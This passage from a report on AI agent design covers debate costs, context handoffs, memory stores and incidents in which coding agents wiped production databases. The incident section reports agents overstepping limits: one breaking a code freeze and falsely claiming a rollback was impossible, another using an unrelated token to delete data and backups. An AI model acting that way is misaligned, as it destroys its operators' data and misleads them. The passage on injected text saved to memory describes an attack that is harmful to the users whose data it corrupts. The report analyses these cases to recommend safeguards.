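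None of these agents used tools, so the results apply more directly to a single judgement, such as whether an email describes damage, than to a chain of actions.

### The full cost of a debate

Thinking tokens are only part of the bill, because agents in a debate also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, expresses the cost of a debate as a number of single samples, where one sample is a model call that reads the prompt and writes an answer. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

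k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term is the number of calls. The second accounts for the messages agents read, because from the second round onwards each agent reads the latest message from each of the K − 1 others. The factor r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than receives in the prompt.

Suppose five agents debate for two rounds and r is 0.5. Their 10 calls use as many tokens as 10 samples. In the second round, each agent reads four messages, or 20 in all, and each message is half the length of a full sample. The reading therefore adds another 10 samples, for a total of 20. Reading grows quickly with team size, and ten agents would use as many tokens as 65 samples. The formula counts tokens read and written equally, so the price also depends on what the provider charges for each and on caching.

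A fair comparison for the five-agent debate is therefore a vote among 20 independent answers. Many studies instead compare a debate with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including those by Kim and by Tran and Kiela. In 318 comparisons, the original studies tested both a single answer and a stronger baseline that combined several independent answers. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 it did no better than the stronger baseline. Across all comparisons with a baseline that used several samples or a matched budget, multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

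This average doesn't describe multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit is better evidence about comparisons with a single model, since it shows how often an apparent benefit of using multiple agents can disappear when the single model gets more attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 exam questions. After three rounds, the debate was right 56.7% of the time and had used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers was right 58.1% of the time and used about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But after the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. An operator who treats agreement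 among agents as a sign that an answer is safe to use would therefore miss many more errors after a debate than with separate answers.

In another test, each agent had only part of the evidence needed to choose among four options. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 24.8% scored by a debate with messages taken from other questions. A vote using nearly the same amount of compute scored 1.0%, but debate's lead over the vote doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. One call with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, while the debate used about 23,600. Stronger models may share evidence better, but a designer has little reason to divide evidence that fits comfortably in one context.

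### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Dividing a long task gives each agent a shorter context, which may reduce errors, but loses information at each handoff. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this trade-off. They measure the unreliability of a step as

g = −log(1 − ε)

where ε is the probability that the step fails. The logarithm turns the multiplication of success probabilities along a chain into addition. In the simplest version of the model, g rises by λ for every token in the context, each step adds k tokens, and each new agent starts from a summary of s tokens. A handoff costs h, measured in the same units as g.

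Suppose a new agent takes over after every step. At step t, the single agent's context contains k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a new agent's, which adds λ(k(t − 1) − s) to its unreliability. Adding this up over L steps and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of dividing the task:

D(L) = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h)

Dividing the task is better when D(L) is positive, which happens when

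L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with steps of 400 tokens, summaries of 300 tokens, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, which corresponds to losing about 2% of runs at each handoff. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so dividing the task starts to help at 22 steps. Handing off after every step is still wasteful, because the best number of steps per agent on a long task is approximately √(2h/(λk)), or about 4.5 in this example. If a longer context does no harm, λ is zero and each handoff only makes failure more likely, which matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

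To test the model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open LLM, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions referred back to others up to twelve steps earlier. One design used a single agent in one growing conversation, and the other started a new agent every five transactions with a note from the previous one. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was over 36,000. Based on the single agent's failure rates at different context lengths and separate measurements of handoffs, the model predicted that dividing the work would start to help at about 10 transactions.

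| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The divided system did better than the single agent at all three ledger lengths, as predicted. At 100 transactions, both wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read 2.0 million tokens and the divided system read 0.2 million, because the single agent reread its growing history at every step. At 20 transactions, the divided system wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent.

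The experiment tested only one small language model, at a low reasoning setting, and included no ledgers short enough for the single agent to do better. Neither design is fit for bookkeeping, which ordinary code does without error. The benefit came from the fresh context, which doesn't require a second agent. The harness could clear one agent's context every five transactions and insert a note, which would count as the same design in Anchan and Sen's model.

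Some failures in long contexts have an even simpler remedy. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic got only slightly worse, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the start of the context, so repeating it next to the question would probably help.

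The content of a handoff matters as much as its timing. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which discs are moved between pegs, in a million steps without an error. Each agent handled one step, and the system chose each move by a vote among several samples. It passed on the exact position of every disc instead of a summary, so the handoffs lost no information. The shop could do the same with an order number, an item and a reason for the refund, but would find it harder with the history of a complicated complaint.

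### Work that divides into independent parts

Dividing a task well among agents can greatly improve accuracy. Anchan and Sen describe a task from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which a model must calculate results for several investors whose transactions are scattered through long price tables. An expert designed a system with separate agents for each investor, some to extract the data and others to do the calculations, and code to coordinate them. GPT-5 scored 96.5% with this system, compared with 57.0% for a vote among several of its answers. The cost rose only from $478 to $555.

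Six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the baseline's cost. The expert's division also barely helped GPT-4o, which rose from 22.1% to 22.6%. Anchan and Sen attribute this to the model often failing even on short steps, which shorter contexts can't fix. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the GPT-5 result as a comparison with unmatched tools, so the expert's tools may account for part of the gain.

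Broad searches are also easy to split among sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the research and creates sub-agents to search in parallel and return condensed findings. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the example of finding every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500. The search for one company doesn't depend on the others, and a single agent would fill its context long before it finished.

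In Anthropic's internal evaluation, the multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent. According to the summary in *Learnings from Building Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Differences in token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. The evaluation is good evidence that parallel sub-agents can use more tokens to produce better research. It doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, for example by researching one company at a time and clearing its context in between.

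In the same month, Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It argued mainly that every action involves decisions that other agents don't know about, so separately produced parts may not fit together. The shop would have this problem if one sub-agent paid a refund while another promised the customer a replacement, though either action alone would be reasonable. Cognition recommended using one agent with a continuous context, and condensing the history if a task became too long. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

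Anthropic's and Cognition's positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Sub-agents that search for facts can usually work separately, and a lead agent can combine their findings later. When sub-agents write code or change records, each action limits what the others can do. The results on financial analysis and PlanCraft follow the same pattern. For a first deployment, this favours using sub-agents only to read and having a single agent make any changes.

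### Choosing a component to fix a measured failure

The shop should first run its single agent several times on a few hundred old cases and record the results and the cost. If the proposed team would cost four times as much, the shop should give the single agent the same budget as the team. It could spend the money on a stronger model, a higher limit on reasoning, or several answers and a vote. The payment can't be repeated for a vote, but the model can judge five times whether an email describes damage before the harness makes one payment.

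Next, the shop should read the failed runs and look for a common cause. Most causes have a remedy that doesn't involve an orchestrator:

| What the failed runs have in common | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The model judges the same case differently from run to run | Several independent answers and a vote |
| Errors become more common as the context grows | Clear the context at a natural break and pass on the essential facts in fixed fields |
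| The format is wrong but the content is right | Repeat the instruction near the end of the context |
| A wrong result looks normal | A check against evidence the agent didn't have, such as the payment record |
| The agent chooses the wrong tool | Fewer tools or clearer descriptions |
| The agent doesn't finish a task with many independent parts | Parallel sub-agents |
| The agent fails even on short, simple steps | A stronger model, or a member of staff |

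The shop should then add only the component that addresses the failure and repeat the test at equal cost. The new system should beat the single agent by more than the normal variation between runs. The shop should also check for failures that a single agent can't have, such as details missing from a handoff or two sub-agents doing the same work. Separate agents can have separate credentials, which may justify a split even if accuracy stays the same.

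If the remedy is parallel sub-agents, code can be the orchestrator whenever the developer knows in advance how to divide the task, as with a list of 65 companies. A model is useful as an orchestrator when the division depends on what the agents find. In that case, using cheaper models for the sub-agents may be a mistake. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams for web research, strong sub-agents with a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse for all three model families. They also found that teams of more than three or four agents left each agent too small a share of a fixed budget.

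The refund agent doesn't need sub-agents, because its four steps depend on each other and its context stays short. If the model sometimes misjudges whether an email describes damage, the shop can try asking it that question several times and using the majority answer.

Suppose the shop also wants to know why complaints about lamps rose last year. If each email only needs a label, such as "broken in transit" or "wrong colour", code can make one model call per email and count the labels. But if the shop has twelve lamp suppliers and each needs its own investigation, code could start one sub-agent per supplier, with read-only tools and a fixed form for the findings. The shop should compare this with one agent that investigates the suppliers in turn, starting each with a fresh context. If the findings are equally good and nobody needs them within the hour, the single agent is better because it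 has fewer parts to maintain.

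## Deciding what the agent keeps in memory

The refund agent has no memory layer, so its reply to a customer's second email about a lamp depends only on that email and the shop's records. The shop could add memory, but stored information can be wrong, out of date or impossible to remove.

### Four places to keep information

The simplest form of memory is the running history, which contains every message and tool result from the current run. It grows with each call and disappears when the run ends.

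The second is what remains after the harness compacts that history. It is usually a summary but can also be a selection from the history, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes.

The third consists of notes or files that the agent writes with a tool and can reopen later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with plain text files, which people can read and correct in any text editor.

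The fourth is a searchable store that lasts between sessions. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) distinguishes vector stores, which search by similarity of meaning, from graph stores, which link facts about the same people or things. Many products don't keep the original text. In Mem0, for example, a model extracts short facts from each conversation and uses them to add to, change or replace older ones.

### One fact from writing to deletion

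Suppose a customer writes in May, "Until the end of June, please send replacements to my office." A searchable store handles this request in five stages:

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The model stores the request | It stores "prefers office delivery" without the end date |
| Selection | The system decides which entries to keep or merge | It discards the entry as a duplicate of an older address |
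| Retrieval | A search finds the entry when a replacement is due | The search returns entries about kettles and misses the address |
| Use | The model applies the request until 30 June | It sends a kettle to the office in August |
| Deletion | The system removes the entry when it expires | A summary elsewhere still contains it |

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) measured losses at the first stages by tracing sample facts through several memory systems. MemoryOS had no entry for 1.6% of the facts and kept the rest intact, while Memory-R2 lost part or all of 27.4%. Facts that survived could also become harder to find when the system spread them over several entries, mixed them with unrelated material or reworded them so much that they no longer resembled the question.

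Deletion often fails too. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) asked agents with five different memory systems to forget or correct facts. The best system carried out 47% of the deletions, three carried out none, and no system made more than 3.7% of the corrections. Some of these failures come from how the researchers connected the systems. For example, Mem0 can delete a record by its number, but the test didn't use that function. A shop should therefore delete entries with code rather than ask the agent to forget them.

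### Long histories and summaries

An agent may be unable to use everything kept in its context, even though some models now accept a million tokens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that tests generally find models can use much less context than advertised. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply as agents' tasks grew longer, and length alone didn't explain the drop. Models had trouble tracking values that changed over many steps, and finding an answer was harder in dense tool output than elsewhere in a context of the same length.

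A summary shortens the context but can't preserve every distinction. *KVMem* (2026) puts this formally. If C is a method of summarising that loses information, there are two different histories H₁ and H₂ for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

A model that has only the summary can't determine which history produced it. "Send it to my office" and "send it to my office until June" might both become "wants office delivery". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) also points out that an agent with no information about what was removed has little reason to search for it.

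In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how long the context could grow, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, before the harness summarised it. The agents worked on long tasks such as replicating research papers and writing software. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both accept a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating papers when the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it did so at 260,000 tokens or later.

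The summaries lost rules, however. The software task had three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files that agents leave on disk. An agent can reread its own code to find out what it has built, but it can't recover a rule that was only in the conversation once a summary drops it.

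Reinserting rules after compression helps an agent keep them. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), the text compressor LLMLingua-2 preserved 55% of the rules in agents' instruction files at first, then 18% and 2% as compression continued. When code reinserted the rules it had detected, the shares were 83%, 65% and 60%. A developer who knows the rules in advance doesn't need to detect them. The shop's harness can insert the refund policy from a fixed file into every model call, so the policy never passes through a summary.

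### Memory systems compared with full history and plain search

He and colleagues compared 11 memory systems with two simpler methods. One put the full history in the context. The other, plain search, cut the original conversations into pieces and retrieved those that best matched the question. The benchmarks tested recall of facts from old chats (LongMemEval), inference of a user's preferences (PersonaMem) and questions that combine or untangle many pieces of information (MINT-Eval). The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.6 Luna:

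| Method | LongMemEval | PersonaMem | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6% | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Full history | 84.0% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Plain search, one round | 82.0% | 45.1% | 29.9% |
| Plain search, two rounds | 90.0% | 48.4% | 34.5% |
| Best memory system | 84.0% | 45.9% | 38.4% |
| Worst memory system | 63.0% | 38.2% | 22.9% |

Only two of the 33 results from memory systems were better than two rounds of plain search, and eight were better than one round. The LongMemEval figures for this model come from about 100 questions, so gaps of a few points are uncertain. He and colleagues note that many benchmark questions suit plain search, which leaves memory systems little room to improve on it. Most usefully for a designer, they found that memory systems do better when they can also search the original text. With a smaller model, adding this search raised the LongMemEval scores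 of three systems by 3 to 9 points.

Other studies also found the simple methods hard to beat. *AMA-Bench* (2026) found that full history was often the best choice on agent tasks, while the results of memory systems varied widely. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), full history scored 66.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 65.6% for the best memory system and 59.4% for Mem0. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), which includes histories of more than 100 million tokens, a coding agent that inspected plain files was more accurate than a system built on retrieval.

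Full history looks weaker in tests by Goel and colleagues. It was the best method on two of their recall benchmarks, but in conversations of a million tokens it answered only 30% of questions correctly, compared with 45% to 60% for the memory systems. However, the full-history agent had a fixed token budget and used only about 122,000 tokens per question, so most of the conversation was missing. On LongMemEval it scored 51% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that scored 84% in He's test. Goel's team had turned off the model's reasoning, and the prompts and judges also differed. Results can therefore vary more between studies than between memory systems, so a designer has to compare the methods on the actual task.

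Full history uses more tokens for each question, while memory systems spend more time storing the conversations beforehand. On Goel's recall benchmarks, full history used 98,000 to 238,000 tokens per question, and the memory systems used 1,200 to 12,000. On LongMemEval, the memory systems' total time per question, including storage, ranged from 106 seconds to more than 25 minutes, compared with under 3 seconds for full history. A memory system becomes worthwhile when many later questions draw on the same long history.

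### Learning from past cases

Some agents store completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this *experience-following*, and it happens with bad examples as well as good ones.

The experiments used agents for querying health records, planning a car's path and classifying network attacks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. One version kept this set fixed, and another added every completed task. A third added only tasks that passed a language model's check, and a fourth added only those that passed a comparison with the correct answer.

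| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks approved by a model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks checked against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, because the agent copied its own errors and then saved the copies. Deleting examples helped only when the quality check was reliable. Xiong and colleagues deleted an example if it had been used more than a set number of times and the average quality of the tasks that used it was below a threshold. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when quality was measured against correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model judged quality. The shop rarely has a correct answer to compare with, unless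 a staff member reviews the case.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 133 programming tasks that it had usually failed without memory. In fresh runs, it solved 35.3% of them without memory and 40.4% with the A-Mem memory system, built from relevant earlier tasks. Memory added 11.4 points on some attempts and lost 6.3 on others, a net gain of about 5. When the history also included unrelated work, the net gain fell to about 3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the agent reusing an entry without checking whether it applied.

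The form of the entries matters too. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared records of what an agent did with rules a model inferred from those records. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents succeeded 40.6% of the time without memory, 53.5% with records, 49.0% with rules and 49.3% with both. The best design, at 59.9%, stored only records, generated new advice for a task when needed and then discarded it.

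Wang and colleagues argue that a bad rule can return after it is deleted. The rule influences what the agent does, the record of that run goes into memory, and a model later infers the same rule from the record. Their evidence for this loop is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

Automatic checks can make stored experience much more useful. In Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues' *Phronix* (2026), the agent stores working code with notes on its use, and the code must at least compile before it is stored. One cheaper model went from solving 29% of programming tasks to 91%, and another went from 27% to 87%. Much of this gain probably comes from reusing solutions when a task recurs. The shop has no comparable check for the statement "the courier dropped my parcel".

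### Wrong, outdated and planted entries

A true statement can become misleading when the system doesn't record who made it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the customer stated a fact or a wish. In the other, the same statement came from a source with no authority to decide the matter, such as a document. Of the 49 combinations of memory system and model, 48 stored some of the statements from these other sources as if the customer had made them. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of those statements.

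In a test that ran from conversation to later action, the agent acted on unauthorised claims in 59 of 350 cases. After the researchers added a source label to each memory entry, it did so in none, and it completed just as many legitimate tasks. In a separate test, seven models acted on 50.3% of unauthorised claims when the entry had no source, 40.5% when its text named the source, and 5.8% when a separate label did.

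Zhan's benchmark counts everything the customer says as authorised. That works for a delivery preference, but a customer's account of what happened to a parcel is only a claim, so the shop has to label it as one.

Entries also go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents that only added entries to memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

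An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses. An ordinary prompt injection affects the run in which the agent reads it, but if the injected text is saved to memory, it can return in any later session whose request resembles it. Goel and colleagues placed misleading or malicious entries in MilaMem, their own prototype, and the entries influenced 60% of 360 answers. When a model screened entries both before storing them and after retrieving them, the share fell to 11.4%. Because the researchers planted the entries themselves, the test doesn't measure how often an attacker could do so. Each figure also comes from a single run.

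### Why memory makes faults harder to reproduce

Without memory, the outcome of a refund request depends on the email, the shop's records, the instructions and chance. Adding memory makes it depend on the stored contents too. In Xu's notation from the start of this report, the model's proposal comes from π(· | o, m), where m is what the harness retrieves. If the stored contents change between Monday and Friday, the same email can lead to a different m and therefore a different decision.

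A new memory entry can change the agent's decision on a case even if the entry is about a different subject. If the harness retrieves the ten closest entries, one new entry can push an old one into eleventh place, where the agent no longer sees it. Running the case again 20 times would show how much the result varies by chance, but only with the current memory store. Investigating a decision the agent made on Monday requires a copy of the memory store as it was on Monday.

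*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a way to provide this. It creates a new version of the memory store each time the system writes to it, and can restore any earlier version for a given user and application. After a rollback, the agent can read only what the restored version contained. If the record of each run includes the version number, a developer can test the old email against the old store. But rolling back the store doesn't undo emails already sent or payments already made.

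### What to store in a first release

A first release should have no lasting memory unless a task needs it. To find out, the shop can read the agent's failed cases and count how many would have succeeded with a fact from an earlier session. It should then check whether those facts are already in another system. For example, code can count a customer's earlier refunds for broken lamps from the payment records, which are more dependable than an agent's notes.

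If the shop does need a store, structured records are easier to check than free text. The request about office deliveries could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Customer | C-2041 |
| Type | Temporary delivery address |
| Value | Office address |
| Source | Customer's email, message 103 |
| Date | 12 May |
| Status | Stated by customer |
| Expires | 30 June |
| Written by | Run 3307, from store version 118 |

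Fixed fields also limit what the agent can save. When Goel and colleagues had a model enforce rules such as "do not retain health information", up to 15.6% of the forbidden facts still got through and 15.5% of the permitted ones were lost. A record with no field for health information is a simpler safeguard, as long as code checks the values.

The source field should point to the original message, so that staff can compare it with the stored entry. It also helps to list the stored entries the agent had read when it wrote a new one. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording these, along with the new entry's writer and any entries it replaces.

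The harness should restrict every search to one customer, using an identity that code has verified, before the model sees any results. This restriction controls access, but an agent can still put one person's data in the wrong message. When Goel's team asked agents to write to other people on a user's behalf, MilaMem disclosed something inappropriate in 57.6% of tasks. A model that screened retrieved entries reduced this to 31.8%, but also slightly reduced helpfulness.

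Every entry needs an expiry date, even if the customer didn't give one, and code should enforce it. Staff also need a page where they can see, correct and delete a customer's entries, and a way to restore an earlier version of the memory store.

### A false claim used a week later

Suppose the shop ignores this advice and lets the agent keep free-text notes. On 3 March, a customer complains about a late kettle and falsely adds that the courier has admitted dropping every parcel sent to that address. The agent apologises for the delay and saves the note "Courier damages this customer's parcels."

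On 10 March, the same customer writes that a lamp "doesn't work". The lamp could have a manufacturing fault or the wrong bulb. Without the note, the agent would have passed the case to staff, because the email doesn't describe damage on arrival. With the note in its context, the model concludes that the courier broke the lamp and calls `issue_refund`. The order belongs to the sender, the lamp arrived less than 30 days ago and nobody has refunded it, so the code's checks all pass and the shop pays €40.

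The agent then saves a second note, "Refunded lamp damaged by courier," which looks like the shop's own finding but rests entirely on the first note. On 11 March, a member of staff notices the false claim and deletes the first note, but the second remains and can support the next refund. If a developer deletes the second note too and reruns the email of 10 March, the agent passes the case to staff, and the fault seems to have gone.

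With structured records, the first note would have been a claim with the status "stated by customer, unverified". The harness could leave such claims out of the context whenever the model assesses damage. If the courier's record matters, code can fetch it directly.

Versions and ancestry would also make the mistake easier to repair. The developer could restore the memory as it was on 10 March, reproduce the refund and find every run that had read the false note. The shop could then delete the entries those runs wrote and review the payments they made.

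## What happened when deployed agents had broad access

The false note about the courier cost the shop only €40, because `issue_refund` can't refund more than the customer paid. Coding agents often have far broader access. Between July 2025 and July 2026, three of them wiped databases and a fourth took down part of a cloud service, all without an attacker. All four damaged *production* systems, the live ones that customers use, rather than copies for development or testing.

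### A code freeze that existed only in the instructions

Replit's service builds and hosts apps from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which banned changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

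According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, so an agent that could build the app could also delete its records. SaaStr's team had assumed the databases were separate, and nobody had deliberately given the agent access to live data.

The deletion is better established than its cause. Lemkin's screenshots show the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match the app's code, which can delete data. But the model generated this explanation afterwards, so it isn't an execution log, and it doesn't explain why the database looked empty before the command ran. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't post the exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

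The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit had a backup, its documentation described the rollback function, and Lemkin recovered the data. According to heise, the project was a demo app, but Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025) and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to TechTarget, Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which may explain the false claim about rollback.

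Separate databases would have prevented the loss, because the agent could then have deleted only test data. This protection works only if the agent and the published app actually use different databases. Replit's current documentation tells users how to check which database their published app uses, including whether they have added a connection of their own.

### Amazon's Kiro and the misconfigured role

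According to the *Financial Times*, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. The newspaper spoke to four people familiar with the outage, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its report.

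Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026 that attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It has since required peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

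Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper also reported that the agent had an operator's permissions. A person with the same role could have made the same mistake, as Amazon argues, but here the agent chose the action. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent held it.

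It is harder to judge whether an approval step would have helped. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask, but Amazon's statements don't show which. They also don't explain what the engineers wanted Kiro to change or why recovery took so long.

### PocketOS and the token for custom domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage,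 at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found an API token, a string of characters that serves as a credential, in an unrelated file. It then deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in one request, which took nine seconds.

The credential was a Railway token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Later reports disagree about this, and Smith (2026) calls it an AWS key in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. But Crane and Railway both published the request, which went to Railway's own address.

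Anysphere makes Cursor, the agent involved, as Information Age reports. Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.6, the model Cursor was running. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, mistakenly describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic".

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, lists narrower tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the token involved had access to the entire account.

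A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted production data. But a token for managing customers' domains probably had to work in production. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where someone can act more than which actions they can take, so a project token might have allowed the same deletion. PocketOS needed a credential that could only change domains.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived at rental counters to collect cars. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway then recovered the missing data and that Crane announced this on 27 April. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them.

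Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. If the API had already had that delay, PocketOS could have undone the deletion, even with the same agent and token.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

An agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the production database of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer wanted to rework the site's comparison pages. The agent had direct access to the Supabase-hosted database and permission to run commands and fix the database's structure on its own.

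The agent used the database tool Prisma to run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it wipes and rebuilds from the project's record of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, including the users table, the reviews table and one with almost 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the database structure from an outdated record, so two tables disappeared completely. The agent then stopped and reported the damage. Backups covered only part of the data, so the developer had to recover or rebuild the rest from other sources.

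People can make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's support forum, azarapersi reports running the same command with a production address and losing every table.

Prisma responded within days. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) calls such cases "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Prisma wiped shadow databases without asking for confirmation, and its documentation only warned users not to enter the wrong address. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked agents from running its most destructive commands until a person consents. Version 8 has no shadow database.

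Madden's post promotes that version, but the forum case supports the argument that the old design was dangerous for anyone. That design doesn't fully explain the loss, because the developer had also given the agent production access. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with production credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

### Which single change would have helped

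The table compares five possible changes. Apart from the facts about existing safeguards, the answers are inferences about what would have happened.

| Change | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | Opus 5 session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | Unlikely, since the freeze already banned changes | Unknown, since the task isn't public | No, since the task was already limited to staging | Perhaps, if it had excluded database repairs |
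| Narrower credential | Yes, if it couldn't change live data | Yes, if it couldn't delete the environment | Yes, if it could only manage domains | Yes, if it could only read live data |
| Separate test and production systems | Yes | Unknown | No, since the token worked in both | Yes, if the agent could reach only the test database |
| Enforced approval step | Probably | Probably, if the reviewer understood the plan | Probably | Uncertain, since the command looked like a comparison |
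| Separate backups | Lemkin recovered the data from an existing backup | Unlikely, since the reported harm was an outage | Recent ones would have limited the loss | Complete ones would have limited the loss |

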